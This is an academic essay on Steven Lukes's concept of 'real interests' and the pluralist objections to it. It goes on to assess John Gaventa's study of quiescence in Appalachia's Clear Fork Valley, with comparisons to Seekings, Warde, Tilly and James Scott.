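In 1974 Lukes claimed that evidence can support or refute a statement about people's real interests. Pluralists had rejected this kind of claim in the 1960s, when they were arguing against theories of class and against Bachrach and Baratz. After his book appeared, other critics added reasons of their own. None of them put forward the whole case, but their points fit together into one argument:

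1. Infinitely many things fail to happen in any town, so an observer who studies them picks the ones that suit him.
2. When people do not act as a theory of their interests predicts, either power has stopped them or the theory is wrong, and nothing decides between the two.
3. To learn what people would want without power, the observer has to imagine all power away, which leaves an empty chooser who belongs to no society and has no reason to want anything.
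4. If he imagines only some of it away, then he, and not the people concerned, chooses which conditions count, and he cannot say when enough of the power has gone.
5. Even then, a third party may be shaping the choice, or the chooser may have become a different person.
6. Anyone who says that people mistake their own interests treats them as dupes.

The conclusion is that nobody can identify real interests that differ from the wants people express.

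### Choosing among things that did not happen

Nelson Polsby argued in 1963 that for every event there must be countless alternatives that did not occur. The council of the mill town never debated the smoke, but it also never debated a tramway or a ban on dogs. A researcher who wants to explain the missing debate about smoke must therefore justify choosing that issue. Polsby accepted one justification, that a significant number of residents wanted the outcome and did not get it. He thought it "obviously inappropriate" for outsiders to choose outcomes that mattered to them but not to the residents, because this would prejudice the research. Raymond Wolfinger added that because the possible nondecisions are endless, people of any ideology can find what they are looking for.

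Researchers who study events also have to choose among them. Dahl examined only three policy areas in New Haven. His rule was that an issue hardly exists until it has the attention of a significant part of the "political stratum", the people who are active in politics. Lukes objects that this rule lets the political system, or the elite within it, set the boundaries of the research (p. 23), so the people whose power is in question help decide what the researcher studies. Polsby's rule has a similar flaw. It works well for wants that people have and cannot satisfy, but the dispute is about whether power has shaped those wants, and the rule excludes that possibility before any research begins.

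The researcher can narrow the choice by giving reasons that other people can check. Soot damages lungs, similar towns have argued about it, and the mill's owner could have raised the subject if he had wanted to. None of these reasons applies to secession. The first reason assumes that lungs matter, and Lukes admits that Crenson's study of air pollution in Gary rests on a similar judgement, although he calls it "scarcely disputable". So Polsby is right that the observer's values influence which silence she studies, but they need not influence what she finds. She may pick the smoke because she dislikes mills and then discover that the residents had compared the soot with the wages and decided for themselves.

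### Power or a mistaken theory

Wolfinger's dilemma is harder to escape. A theory that people want clean air predicts complaints in the mill town, but no one complains. If the researcher attributes their silence to the mill's power, she protects her theory from the only evidence she has. Polsby thought that theories of class interest became "metaphysical rather than empirical" in the same way.

Lukes answers on page 41 that the pluralists draw a conclusion about the world from a difficulty of method. It may be hard, or even impossible, to show that someone has exercised power, but it does not follow that nobody has. He is right, and this counts against anyone who treats a town's lack of open conflict as proof that no power is at work. But it is a weak answer to Wolfinger, whose point was that we cannot tell. Saying that hidden power might exist does not help a researcher find out whether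 it does.

His better reply is that Dahl's claims about power also depend on a counterfactual. Suppose a mayor wants a new road, some councillors oppose it, and the mayor wins. Dahl would count this as a success for the mayor, assuming that the road would not have gone ahead without him. But the state might have built it anyway, or the councillors might have opposed it only to please their voters and been relieved to lose. So even in open conflict, the researcher has to infer the counterfactual. Polsby could fairly respond that open conflict comes closest to an experimental test, so Dahl's inferences are usually safer than inferences about a town without open conflict. But both are inferences of the same kind, and a pluralist who accepts some of them needs a reason for rejecting all the others.

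Wolfinger was also wrong to say that nothing can decide between his two explanations, because they predict different things. If the mill's power keeps residents from complaining, similar towns without a dominant mill should complain more, and the residents may well start to complain if the mill loses that power. If people care less about air than the theory assumes, neither should happen. John Gaventa, a political scientist, tried to answer the pluralists empirically by tracing the history of a coal valley in Appalachia.

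Such comparisons help only if the researcher is willing to accept results that count against her claim. Lukes is not entirely reassuring about this, since he wrote in 2005 that if attempts to find the third dimension in a falsifiable form fail, this shows only that "we lack the methodological tools and skills" (p. 64). That is reasonable caution about power in general, but Wolfinger's criticism applies in full to a researcher who says it about one town after finding that the towns without a mill are just as indifferent to soot.

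### The empty chooser

Alan Bradshaw published the first critique of *Power: A Radical View* in 1976. He doubted that anyone would be left to choose under relative autonomy. In the mill town, the researcher might first remove the mill's influence over the residents. But the church, the school and their parents also had power over them. If she removes all of that too, the people who remain have no language, loyalties or habits, and asking what they think about the smoke makes no sense.

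This is true, but Lukes asked only for "relative" autonomy, not the removal of every influence. In 2005 he also clarified that living by one's own nature does not mean living by a nature that existed before one's upbringing (p. 117). A resident who chooses independently of the mill is still influenced by her parents' religion and her friends' opinions.

Lukes finds a more extreme version of the same worry in the work of the French philosopher and historian Michel Foucault. In some of his writings, Foucault suggested that power makes people entirely what they are, and many of his readers concluded that nobody can be more autonomous than anybody else. Lukes replies that we could not then understand how people ever resist, and he notes that Foucault himself later disowned the idea. The reply seems sound, because a person who hears only what her employer wants her to hear is less free to make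 up her mind than one who hears several sides, even though other people have shaped them both.

So Bradshaw's point defeats a theory of wants formed under no influence at all, but Lukes did not hold such a theory. The narrower claim, that B's real interests are what B would want without A's influence in particular, has its own difficulties, which the sociologist Ted Benton examined in a 1981 article.

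### Who sets the conditions

Lukes made B the judge of her own real interests, but Benton pointed out that an observer selects the conditions under which B chooses. Lukes's example of such conditions was democratic participation. The fundamentalist Christian who refuses life-saving treatment might reply that she knows her own mind best when she prays alone, and an economist might prefer to see what she does with her own money. She could give a different answer in each setting, so whoever chose the setting would greatly influence the result.

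The observer could try to avoid this problem by letting B choose the conditions as well. Most people would probably not want to rely on an opinion they held only because a newspaper had hidden a report from them. But a woman whose church has taught her that doubt is a sin will choose conditions that protect her from doubt. If the observer overrules her, he is again choosing the conditions himself, so Benton seems to be right about this.

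He was also right to ask how the observer knows when enough of A's power has gone. Suppose the mill sells its newspaper and the residents still do not mind the soot. The researcher may say that forty years of teaching do not wear off quickly. If the residents are still content ten years later, she can say it again. She can avoid this only by deciding in advance how long she will wait and what would change her mind. Her claim can then be proved wrong, but it is also more modest, because she will have learned only what the residents want ten years after the sale, which may not be what they would have wanted if the mill had never owned the newspaper.

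### The third party and the different person

Suppose instead that the residents do begin to complain after the sale. Benton's next objection is that someone else, C, may have taught them to complain. For example, an environmental group may have come from the city that year with leaflets about lung disease.

If the researcher only wants to know whether the mill's newspaper had kept people content, C is a familiar problem. She can look for a town that received the leaflets while its mill kept its newspaper, and another that received no leaflets but whose mill sold up. She may not find such towns, and any two towns will differ in other ways, but historians and epidemiologists face the same difficulties and still learn from imperfect comparisons.

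C is a much bigger problem for a claim about real interests, and finding more towns does not solve it, because people who escape one influence are always under another. The researcher has to explain why the wants residents have after reading the leaflets are more truly their own than the wants they had after reading the newspaper. The natural answer, which may well be true, is that the leaflets informed them and the newspaper misled them. This is a judgement about the two influences, and the absence of the mill is not enough to establish it. David West's 1987 definition of power, which Social Theory Applied quotes, centres on a judgement of this kind.

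Benton's last difficulty is that an observer who changes B's circumstances enough may be describing someone else. How serious this is depends on how far back the change reaches. Suppose a millhand reads the suppressed report on coughs one evening and wants smoke controls by the next morning. He is plainly the same man, and his new opinion is a good guide to his interests. But if the Christian patient had grown up outside her church, she would have had different memories, friends and hopes, and it is hard to see why that other woman's wishes should have any authority over the actual patient.

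This is a problem for the idea of real interests, because the cases that most concern writers on the third dimension often begin in childhood. The subjection of women, as John Stuart Mill described it, is an example. Researchers can still study how upbringing affects people's wants by comparing groups who grew up differently, which doesn't require the same person to exist in both conditions. But the comparison gives them no reason to tell a particular woman that the other group's wants are really hers.

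### Dupes and false consciousness

Colin Hay, a British political scientist, objected in 1997 that the approach is condescending because it presents ordinary people as dupes who cannot see their own interests and academics as the enlightened few who can. The complaint has a long history because of the phrase "false consciousness". In an 1893 letter, Friedrich Engels applied the phrase to thinkers who do not know the real motives behind their own ideas. Later Marxists used it for the mistaken outlook of a whole class, and party officials could then use it to dismiss workers who disagreed with them.

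Lukes used the idea of real interests without the Marxist theory of history behind it, and Bradshaw accused him of "employing a Marxian notion in a very non-Marxist way". A Marxist can at least cite that theory as the source of his knowledge of workers' interests, even if it is a bad source. Lukes acknowledged the problem in 2005, writing that talk of real interests sounds presumptuous and, without Marxist assumptions, seems to have no basis.

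He then considered three reasons people might dislike it (pp. 145–146). The first two are that Marxists care only about class and that they have been dogmatic, and he thought both complaints were justified. The third is an objection to anyone judging from the outside that power has shaped another person's beliefs, and he rejected it. To say that someone has misled B is to make a judgement that differs from B's own, so an observer who could never make such a judgement could never report that anyone had been deceived.

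An observer must be able to judge people's interests by more than their own opinions. Otherwise, if a salesman sells a widow worthless shares and she is delighted with them, the observer has to record a good investment, which is absurd. Pluralists also rely on a standpoint of their own. Polsby's view that people's interests are whatever preferences they show is a theory he brings to the town he studies, and some residents might disagree, saying that they often want things that are bad for them.

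An outside view can also be open to correction. Lukes quotes a survey of widows and widowers, reported by the economist Amartya Sen, that the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health carried out in 1944, a year after the Bengal famine. Among the widowers, 48.5 percent said they were ill or in "indifferent" health, compared with only 2.5 percent of the widows, although women were considerably worse off in both health and nutrition. An observer can judge the widows' health without any special insight into their minds. Doctors can examine them, other doctors can repeat the examination, and the observer will have to withdraw the judgment if the widows turn out to be well.

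Even so, the survey does not prove that the widows were deceived. Some may have known that they were ill and thought it improper to complain to a stranger. Others may have compared themselves with the people they had seen die. The figures also do not show who or what had taught them to expect so little. The survey is good evidence that a person's report of her own condition can be badly wrong, but much weaker evidence of power.

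The word "dupe" in Hay's charge also appears in Lukes's own text. To explain how power impairs people's judgement, Lukes quotes a passage in which the seventeenth-century philosopher Spinoza describes one man as "the dupe of the second" (p. 115). Lukes's defence is that everybody is liable to this. People deceive themselves, misread statistics and change their answers when someone rewords a question, and he points out that whole professions now make a living from such errors. On this account, being misled is common and does not suggest that the poor are less intelligent than anyone else.

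Lukes also thinks no one is wholly a dupe, since such power is only ever partly effective. He quotes the black American thinker W. E. B. Du Bois on "double consciousness", the experience of always seeing oneself through the eyes of a contemptuous world. People in this position have taken in the contempt and are still hurt by it, but they know where it comes from, so they are hardly dupes. This helps answer another complaint on Social Theory Applied, that people whose interests have been shaped by others could never free themselves and would have to wait for someone else to do it. That would follow only if the shaping left them with no thoughts of their own.

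However, if anyone can be misled, so can the researcher. She grew up with newspapers too, and she may have learned at university to see domination wherever people are content. She may still be right about the mill town, but when she and the residents disagree, she cannot claim to be right just because she is the researcher. She needs specific evidence, such as the report on coughs and proof that the owner suppressed it.

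In 2005 Lukes kept the term "false consciousness" but used it for the results of a power to mislead. This is an improvement, since a researcher can investigate who misled people and about what, but it also limits what the term can cover. If the residents believe that soot is harmless, their belief is false, and the owner may have caused it. But an old man may know exactly what the soot does and still prefer to stay near his friends and die a few years sooner. A researcher may think he chose poorly, but she cannot call his choice false in the same sense.

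### Unknowable or uncertain

Some of these objections hold. Observers do choose their questions and conditions partly by their values, some other influence always remains when A's is removed, and someone with a very different childhood is not a good authority on what B should want. Together, these objections defeat the idea that B's real interests are a single set of wants, hidden under A's influence, that research could uncover by removing enough of that influence.

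These difficulties do not show that nothing can be known about real interests. Frederick Frey, a political scientist whom Lukes quotes at the end of his 1974 essay, mocked the pessimists for taking difficult things and deciding that "with just a little more effort, we can make them seem impossible". Lukes concedes that evidence for the relevant counterfactuals "will never be conclusive" (p. 52). But the same is true of most claims about historical causes, and people do not usually conclude that the causes of wars are unknowable.

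A researcher can test whether the owner suppressed the report, and whether residents who later read it wanted smoke controls when similar people who had not read it did not. If she finds both, she has good grounds for saying that the mill changed what people wanted by keeping them ignorant. To say that clean air is in their real interest, she also has to claim that what people want when they know the facts should count for more than what they want when they don't. Most people would accept this, and she can argue for it, but someone who rejects it has not made a mistake about the evidence.

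Sometimes even the causal claim cannot yet be established. If every town in the region has a mill with a newspaper, and everyone alive grew up reading one, the researcher has nobody to compare the residents with. She may be right to suspect that they would otherwise have minded the smoke, but until a comparison becomes possible, Wolfinger's dilemma remains and she ought to say that she does not know.

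## Gaventa's study of an Appalachian coal valley

John Gaventa studied the Clear Fork Valley, a coal-mining area on the border between Kentucky and Tennessee, to find evidence that could settle Wolfinger's dilemma. He did the research for a doctorate at Oxford, supervised by Lukes, and published it in 1980 as *Power and Powerlessness*. The book is still the best-known attempt to find the third dimension of power in a real community.

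The valley was rich in coal, but its people were poor. Many had no work, and miners risked losing limbs or dying of black lung, a disease caused by breathing coal dust. The American Association, a British-owned company, held most of the land and the coal. *The Struggle for Sustainable Development in Appalachia's Mineral Rich Mountains* (Harley and Wexner, 2022) explains that across Central Appalachia, coal revenue quickly left the region, leaving little to tax for schools and health care.

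Gaventa asked why people in this position mostly kept quiet, and when they began to rebel. In *Power and Powerlessness in an Appalachian Valley*, Gaventa (2018) quotes the original question: why does one find, "or appear to find, quiescence" where one might expect upheaval? He uses "quiescence" for the absence of protest among people who appear to have cause for it. The words "or appear to find" allow that the valley may have been less quiet than it looked.

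Gaventa's account runs from the company's arrival in the late 1880s to the 1970s, covering first how the relations of power formed and then how they lasted. He used old newspapers, public records, election returns and interviews, and he knew many of the people he wrote about. He worked in the region as a scholar and activist from 1971 to 1996, partly at the Highlander Center, a school in Tennessee that trains community and labour groups. This work gave him access to people who would not have talked to a stranger with a questionnaire. He also wanted the residents to challenge the company, and his own presence was one of the changes in the valley during the years he studied.

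### How to tell consent from power

Bachrach and Baratz had told researchers to presume consensus when they found no grievances, but Gaventa thought researchers should investigate the consensus. Knowt's *Power and Powerlessness*, an anonymous set of study notes on his opening chapter, outlines the procedure. The researcher talks to people who take no part in politics as well as those who do. She traces how the apparent agreement developed to find out whether people chose it or power shaped it. She also studies how beliefs spread, for example through schooling or the press, and looks for links between what the powerful did or said and what the powerless came to think.

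This would give the researcher a mechanism, but she also needs to know what people would think and do without the power. Gaventa suggested looking at "abnormal times", when the power weakens or disappears, to see whether people's ideas and actions change. The researcher can also watch what happens when outsiders offer help or new opportunities, or compare equally poor groups who live under different relations of power.

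If a researcher can show neither a mechanism nor a counterfactual, she has to allow that people's quiet may reflect what they really value. This rule is the most important part of Gaventa's design because it lets evidence count against a claim of hidden power. Dahl and Wolfinger had complained that believers in hidden power never said what would change their minds, but Gaventa did.

Gaventa also answered Polsby's question about which of the countless non-events a researcher should study. Following Frederick Frey, he began with glaring inequalities that the people who have less do nothing to reduce. Others can check whether such an inequality exists. But this approach assumes that people who have less usually want more, which is safer to assume about some goods than others. Nearly everyone in a mining valley wants healthy lungs, but some may care much less about who owns the mountain behind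 their house.

### Why quiet leads to more quiet

Lukes had presented the three dimensions mainly as rival views of power. Gaventa treated them as sets of mechanisms that one company can use together, and he argued that each strengthens the others.

If a company defeats its tenants in an open dispute over rent, it gains money and influence that it can use to keep the next dispute off the agenda, by threatening the tenants' leaders or giving them jobs. If the tenants then expect to lose and stop complaining, the company has time to work on its reputation, and the tenants' children grow up where nobody challenges it. The children may come to think that the company has a right to the land, or that people like them cannot change anything. In *Powerlessness and Politics*, the South African political scientist Seekings quotes Gaventa's conclusion that "power is accumulative by nature".

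Gaventa's account supplies the feedback mechanism that Jon Elster had demanded and Lukes had not identified. The company benefits from the tenants' silence and uses that benefit to make further silence more likely. People who lose often enough may become fatalistic even if nobody sets out to make them so.

On this theory, rebellion has to undo the process in reverse order. People must first see their situation as a grievance, then organise and force the issue onto the agenda, before they can win a decision. But success on one issue can give them the confidence and organisation to take up another, so protest can accumulate too.

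### From the boom to the strikes of the 1930s

In the late 1880s Alexander Arthur, an agent for British investors, bought tens of thousands of acres around the Cumberland Gap for the American Association. He built a town there and named it Middlesborough after the English steel town. Thousands of people moved in within a few years. The boom collapsed in the early 1890s, when the money from London ran out and a financial panic hit the United States, but the company kept the land.

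Mountain farmers gave up their land without much organised resistance. One-dimensional power explains much of this, since the company had capital and lawyers, and few of the farmers had ever sold mineral rights. Gaventa also found the beginnings of a manufactured consensus. The town's promoters and press celebrated industry as progress and described mountain life as backward. This could plausibly have weakened resistance, but it is hard to tell how much it mattered to a farmer who had seldom seen so much cash and did not know what the coal under his fields was worth.

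Coal operators leased the land and built camps for their miners. In a company town, the operator was the miner's employer and landlord and often owned the only shop, so a man who made trouble could lose his wages, house and credit on the same day. This is a clear example of the second dimension of power. Gaventa, as quoted by Seekings, argues that "the constant possibility" of coercion, more than its actual use, keeps people from challenging the powerful. The miners' silence is therefore little evidence that power had shaped their wants, because a miner who hated the company and one who admired it both had good reason to keep quiet.

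Gaventa studied the Depression as an abnormal time, and he dates the rise and suppression of protest to 1929–1933. Mine owners in south-eastern Kentucky cut wages, and miners turned to the communist-led National Miners Union and went on strike. The owners and local authorities responded with arrests and evictions, and in February 1932 a mine guard shot and killed Harry Simms, a young union organiser. Opponents also told the miners, many of whom were devout, that the union's leaders did not believe in God. Some of its local supporters left for that reason, and the union soon collapsed.

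The strikes are good evidence that the miners' earlier quiet was not contentment. But they do not show what miners would have wanted if the owners' power had weakened, because that power was as great as ever and living conditions had become much worse. A miner who thought the company's terms fair while it paid him properly could have gone on strike when it stopped doing so.

All three dimensions seem to have contributed to the union's defeat. The owners won the open fight, and evictions and the fear of more evictions kept other miners from joining it. The attack on the union's atheism looks like a use of the third dimension, since it changed what the miners thought of their own union. But the charge was largely true, and miners who had been religious all their lives may have decided for themselves that they did not want to follow communists. Lukes has trouble counting persuasion by a true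 statement as power.

### Loyalty to the union's leaders

The United Mine Workers of America organised these coalfields after 1933, when a new federal law protected the right to join a union. The union's president, John L. Lewis, became a hero. Gaventa remembers seeing his picture on the walls of many homes in the valley, alongside pictures of Franklin Roosevelt and John Kennedy.

By 1969 Lewis had retired and Tony Boyle, whom he had promoted, ran the union. Joseph "Jock" Yablonski stood against Boyle that year on a reform programme. Boyle won by roughly 80,000 votes to 46,000. Three weeks later, gunmen murdered Yablonski, his wife and his daughter. Officials of District 19, the part of the union that included the valley, had recruited the killers, and a jury later convicted Boyle of ordering the murders.

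People in the valley had stayed loyal to Boyle. According to Seekings, they actively opposed the reformers, even though the reformers' demands resembled the valley's own grievances. Gaventa explained this partly by dependence, since the union was powerful in their lives and retired miners relied on it for their pensions. The leadership also controlled much of what members heard about the union. On Gaventa's account, the leadership could make members feel weaker still and draw on the loyalty Lewis had earned.

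This is the book's best evidence for the third dimension, because fear would explain a miner's silence but explains less well why he campaigned against people who wanted what he wanted. It is not conclusive, though, because a frightened man had good reason to make a show of loyalty in a union whose officials were willing to hire murderers. The votes are weak evidence too, since a federal judge threw out the result in 1972 because of the leadership's violations of election law. Boyle lost the new election that December to Arnold Miller, a reformer. Many miners elsewhere were therefore ready to drop Boyle once they had a fairer vote, although the murders had also given them a new reason to.

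### Local elections

In county politics, too, residents did not use their votes to challenge the people who governed them. They had acute grievances against the local elite but supported conservative candidates and rarely raised those grievances in campaigns. Gaventa wrote that the conflict that reached local politics was "rarely substantive compared with what could emerge".

Competition between leaders, which Dahl had relied on to protect citizens, could do little in this valley. Seekings notes that power was concentrated at the top and that poor people had little chance to play one candidate against another. The elite also controlled access to many of the things poor people needed to live on, so a family that might lose a job or a benefit had a reason to vote with the elite whatever it thought of the company.

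Gaventa argues that the powerful gain a lot from leaving things as they are, but "the costs of challenge are potentially higher for the powerless". This makes the residents' choice look quite rational. If so, local voting mostly belongs to the second dimension, because the residents knew what was wrong but thought it too dangerous or futile to say so, and no one had to change what they wanted.

### Protest in the 1970s

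In the 1970s residents of the valley and the surrounding coalfields began organised protests. Gaventa recounts that the area's first two large community groups grew out of activists' research into who owned the land. One, now called Statewide Organizing for Community eMpowerment, worked in Tennessee, and the other, Kentuckians for the Commonwealth, worked in Kentucky. They fought destructive mining and unequal taxes. Other residents set up the Woodland Community Land Trust to hold land outside the companies' control.

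These events fit the order that Gaventa's theory predicts, in which people recognise a grievance, organise and then try to win a decision. They are also his clearest example of ideas changing along with circumstances. Residents who learned how much land the companies held, and how little tax the companies paid on it, had something specific to complain about. Giving them the figures apparently made a difference, as it should have if ignorance had kept them quiet.

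But residents had also become less dependent on the coal companies. Machines had been replacing miners since the 1950s, so fewer people had a mining job to lose, and the War on Poverty had brought new federally funded programmes to Appalachia that the companies did not run. This could explain the protests without any change in what people wanted. Both probably mattered, since land records are more useful to people who can risk acting on them.

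Ted Benton's objection about a third party applies especially strongly here because Gaventa himself was one of the outsiders who helped. His procedure explicitly includes watching what happens when third parties bring new resources, but a sceptic can still say that the activists taught residents to resent a company they had been content with. To answer this objection, Gaventa would need a similar valley that received no such help, or one that received it while the company's power was still at its height. He relied mainly on one valley at different times, whereas Crenson could compare many cities.

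### Did Gaventa find real interests or assume them?

According to Knowt, Gaventa defined interests as what people would pursue if they were free from the constraints of power. This is close to Lukes's 1974 definition, and it makes the residents the judges of their own interests. But Gaventa chose to study the valley because he already thought its people had cause to rebel, so he assumed something about their interests before he began.

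Gaventa supported the assumption with much more than evidence of the valley's poverty. Many miners demanded better pay in the 1930s, when they had a union willing to fight, and residents demanded fairer taxes and an end to destructive mining in the 1970s, when they had data and organisers. These demands came from people in the valley, and outsiders could verify the harms they concerned.

The strikers' and activists' choices do not reveal a single set of real interests. Most strikers of 1932 did not want communism, and some valued their religion more than the union that promised to raise their wages. The activists of the 1970s were a minority, and others may have disagreed with them about the land or not cared. All these people also chose under some influence, whether from organisers, preachers or Gaventa. So the study supports the claim that power had kept residents from voicing certain demands,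 and it makes a good case that they had an interest in pursuing them. It does not establish what residents as a whole would have wanted if the American Association had never come.

A researcher can show that power distorted people's wants without knowing everything they would want in its absence. But Gaventa has to show that people's opinions changed, not just that they began saying what they already thought, and most of his episodes could be explained either way.

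### Whether fear and dependence explain the same facts

There are at least three explanations for a valley that does not protest, and they predict different things.

| Explanation | What people want | What they say in private | What happens when the danger passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear and dependence | Change | They complain | They act soon, if they can organise |
| Resignation | Change, though they think it impossible | They complain but see no point in acting | They wait until someone shows that protest can work |
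| Shaped wants | Little or no change | They defend the company or never think of blaming it | They stay quiet unless their beliefs change |

Seekings applied the first explanation in Gaventa's book to black townships around Johannesburg and Pretoria between about 1973 and 1985. Under apartheid, the state could take away a resident's house, job or right to live in the city, and open protest was rare for much of the period, but people found safer ways to act. They settled disputes in their own courts to keep the police out, and a Soweto headmaster, T. W. Kambule, got round an order to teach in Afrikaans by ignoring it. The council in Duduza rejected a rent increase in 1982–83, and the state cut off its development funds.

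Seekings argues that the townships offered outlets for complaint because the state did not fully control their councils, while in Gaventa's valley any complaint risked looking disloyal. Residents who used these outlets had clearly not accepted their situation. If he is right, people in the valley may have been quieter only because complaining was more dangerous there, and a researcher could not infer from their silence that they were more content.

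The English town of Lancaster is a closer comparison, because its main employers also dominated local life. In *Conditions of Dependence*, Warde (1990) asked why its large factory workforce produced such a weak labour movement. In 1911 a socialist candidate tied with his opponent at 472 votes in a ward that was home to many employees of Lord Ashton, the biggest manufacturer. The socialist lost on the returning officer's casting vote, but Ashton was still furious. He sacked known members of the Independent Labour Party, warned his workers that he would not raise their wages, and stopped giving money to the town. The local party shrank from 213 members in 1908 to 130 in 1912, and Labour contested hardly any council elections for nearly two decades.

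Ashton had withdrawn from local politics by then, but the one heavy defeat he had inflicted kept people quiet long after he left, as Gaventa's account of accumulation would predict. Warde reads Gaventa as saying that people's "sense of powerlessness" causes quiescence, and he modifies the theory by stressing how much workers really depended on their employers. He rejects the idea that Lancaster's workers simply deferred to their betters. He thinks they became more assertive in the late 1960s because the conditions that had held them back disappeared as the town lost its industry.

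Lancaster also had workers who praised Ashton without any visible prompting. In 1909, after a co-operative movement newspaper criticised his low wages, men in one of his factories put up notices saying he was a good employer. Some may have meant it, and others may have wanted the foreman to see them doing it. It is similarly unclear whether the miners who supported Boyle were sincere.

Dependence can therefore explain most of what happened in the Clear Fork Valley. It explains the company towns almost completely and the local voting nearly as well. It is weakest at explaining the active opposition to the union reformers. Resignation probably explains more than Gaventa's critics allow, because the valley's people were defeated so often, but whether it belongs to the third dimension is partly a matter of definition. A man who has given up hope of owning his land may still want it, or he may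 have stopped wanting it because he gave up hope. In the second case power has changed his wants, but only extensive private conversation would show which had happened.

### A different reading of the valley

In *Extending Gaventa* (2016), Judson Abraham suggests that Gaventa could have gone further by drawing on Michel Foucault. Abraham proposes a "fourth face" of power, in which relations of power produce the kinds of people who take part in them, and applies it to community media projects in the valley in the 1960s and 1970s. On his reading, residents who spoke out in these projects practised what Foucault called *parrhesia*, or frank and risky truth-telling, and so became new kinds of political actors.

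This is a good description of how speaking in public can change someone, but it poses a problem for the idea of real interests. If the projects turned the residents into new people, what they said afterwards is poor evidence of what they had wanted before. Gaventa's argument depends on some continuity in who they were, so that a woman who complains about strip mining in 1975 can recognise that she had reason to complain in 1965.

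Abraham also suggests treating welfare fraud as resistance to officials who tried to make claimants into a certain sort of person. Some claimants may have seen it that way, but need alone can explain why a family with too little money would claim more than the rules allow. Evidence about what the claimants thought they were doing would help, as it would for the quiet voters.

### Gaventa's return to the valley

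In 2018 Gaventa looked again at the valley and its surroundings. Mining had largely disappeared, except for strip mines that employed few people. In the nearest town, most jobs were in health care, social assistance, motels and fast food. The minerals seemed to have passed from British to American and then to Chinese owners, though he found it hard to tell who really owned them. The area was still very poor, and rates of opioid addiction were four to six times the national average.

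The valley's mining communities had once been union and Democratic strongholds, but in 2016 Donald Trump won about 80 percent of the vote in the four counties that the valley crosses. Gaventa points out that the shift had begun by 2008 and that the figures cover whole counties, including areas with no history of mining. The valley's own vote is therefore hard to work out.

Gaventa's procedure requires a mechanism and a counterfactual before this vote for Trump can be treated as a new case of the third dimension, with poor people supporting a billionaire against their own interests. Some may have voted for him because they thought the Democrats had abandoned coal, a reason that people can argue about without calling anyone deceived.

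The political scientist James Scott had criticised Gaventa's first book for focusing so much on quiescence that it could miss resistance, and Gaventa called this one of the most useful critiques he had received. Gaventa (2019) objected that commentators explained Appalachian conservatism with cultural stereotypes and ignored the region's long record of protest. He pointed to the community groups, which had grown statewide while the same counties were voting Republican. But he admitted that dozens of local campaigns together had little influence on national politics, and warned that a researcher who looks only for resistance may exaggerate what it achieves.

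The end of coal may not have brought the abnormal time that his procedure calls for. A company that employs hardly anyone cannot threaten many people with the sack, but it could still own the land. Gaventa and Schwartzman (2026), in *Power and Just Transitions*, conclude from interviews and years of involvement in the valley that new forms of power appeared as coal declined while old ones remained. If so, what residents have said and done since the mines closed cannot show what they would want without that power.

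## Other explanations of why people comply

Fear and dependence account for most of the quiet in the Clear Fork Valley, but people put up with harmful arrangements for other reasons too. In 1991 the American sociologist Charles Tilly asked why subordinates comply if domination so consistently hurts their interests, and he listed the available answers. Lukes reproduces the list near the start of the 2005 edition (p. 10):

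1. Subordinates are rebelling all the time, but covertly.
2. They get enough in return to make them acquiesce most of the time.
3. They pursue other things they value, such as esteem or identity, and this involves them in the system that exploits them.
4. Mystification, repression or a lack of alternative ideas keeps them unaware of their true interests.
5. Force and inertia hold them in place.
6. Resistance is costly, and most of them lack the means.

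Tilly's seventh answer was "all of the above", and Lukes agrees. He thinks the fourth answer pinpoints the third dimension, but the two don't match exactly. The fourth answer covers a lack of alternative ideas, so it would apply if nobody in the mill town had ever heard that a council can limit smoke, even if the mill did nothing to keep this from them. Tilly also assumes that an observer already knows what the subordinates' interests are, which Polsby would have disputed.

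### Rebellion in disguise

James Scott, who had criticised Gaventa for overlooking resistance, made the fullest case for Tilly's first answer. He began with fourteen months of fieldwork in a Malaysian rice-farming village of seventy households, which he called Sedaka in *Weapons of the Weak* (1985). Combine harvesters had arrived in 1976 and eliminated two-thirds of the wage work open to smallholders and landless labourers. The poor mostly conformed in public, but among themselves they gossiped about the rich, gave them rude nicknames and told stories about a grasping landlord known as Haji Broom.

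Scott argued that a researcher cannot infer people's opinions from their behaviour. Tenants who pay a higher rent may think the increase is reasonable and overdue, or that the landlord wants to drive them off the land. Asking them may not settle the matter, because they may have an interest in misstating their views. As a precaution, Scott spent most of his last two months in Sedaka collecting villagers' comments on his findings, and he changed his analysis in response. This is a better check than a single interview, though the villagers still knew that he was writing a book about them.

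In *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990), Scott extended the argument to slavery, serfdom, the caste system and other severe forms of rule. He called what subordinates say and do in front of the powerful the "public transcript", and what they say among themselves the "hidden transcript". Most historical records preserve the public transcript, in which slaves and serfs seem to endorse their own subordination. Scott looked for the hidden one in slave quarters and secret religious meetings, and in disguised forms such as songs, jokes, rumours and folktales. The philosopher Daniel Little calls this book less empirical than the Malaysian study (*Analyzing peasant consciousness*, Understanding Society, 2009). It covers far more societies, but Scott could not ask slaves whether he had interpreted their folktales correctly.

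Scott used this evidence against two theories of false consciousness. On the "thick" theory, subordinates believe in the values that justify their subordination. On the "thin" theory, they believe only that the social order is natural and inevitable, so they resign themselves to it. Scott thought the thick theory generally untenable, because the hidden transcripts are full of contempt for the powerful. Against the thin theory, he pointed out that slaves and peasants imagined their situation reversed or abolished. They also rebelled fairly often and almost always lost, so if they misjudged their chances, they were too hopeful.

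The evidence against the thick theory is strong for the people whose private talk has survived. Uprisings are weaker evidence. They show that some slaves in some places were not resigned, but a revolt by a few hundred is little evidence of whether the thousands who did not join were resigned.

### Where Scott looked

Lukes accepts Scott's evidence but denies that it refutes either theory (pp. 124–132). Scott took most of it from societies where coercion was open and brutal, and Lukes suspects that willing compliance is least likely there. Scott himself wrote that coercion "virtually inoculates the complier against willing compliance", since people who act under a large threat don't need to find other reasons for what they do.

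Lukes says this hypothesis is by no means obviously true, but it has some experimental support. In 1959 the psychologists Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had students do a boring task and then tell the next participant that it was interesting. Students who received one dollar for saying so later rated the task as more enjoyable than those who received twenty. A short laboratory experiment is a poor model of living under a landlord for a lifetime. But if the same thing happens outside the laboratory, people are most likely to come to believe what they say in public when they are under little pressure to say it, and Scott's cases provide little evidence about such situations.

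Scott allowed two exceptions to his argument. Subordinates may accept their position if they have some prospect of rising out of it, or if those in charge have abolished every space where subordinates can talk freely. He thought neither applied to the large systems of domination he was studying. But the first exception is very wide, because most workers in a modern democracy have some prospect of promotion, or hope that their children will do better. Scott also cited studies of working-class values in liberal democracies as support, which is hard to reconcile with this exception.

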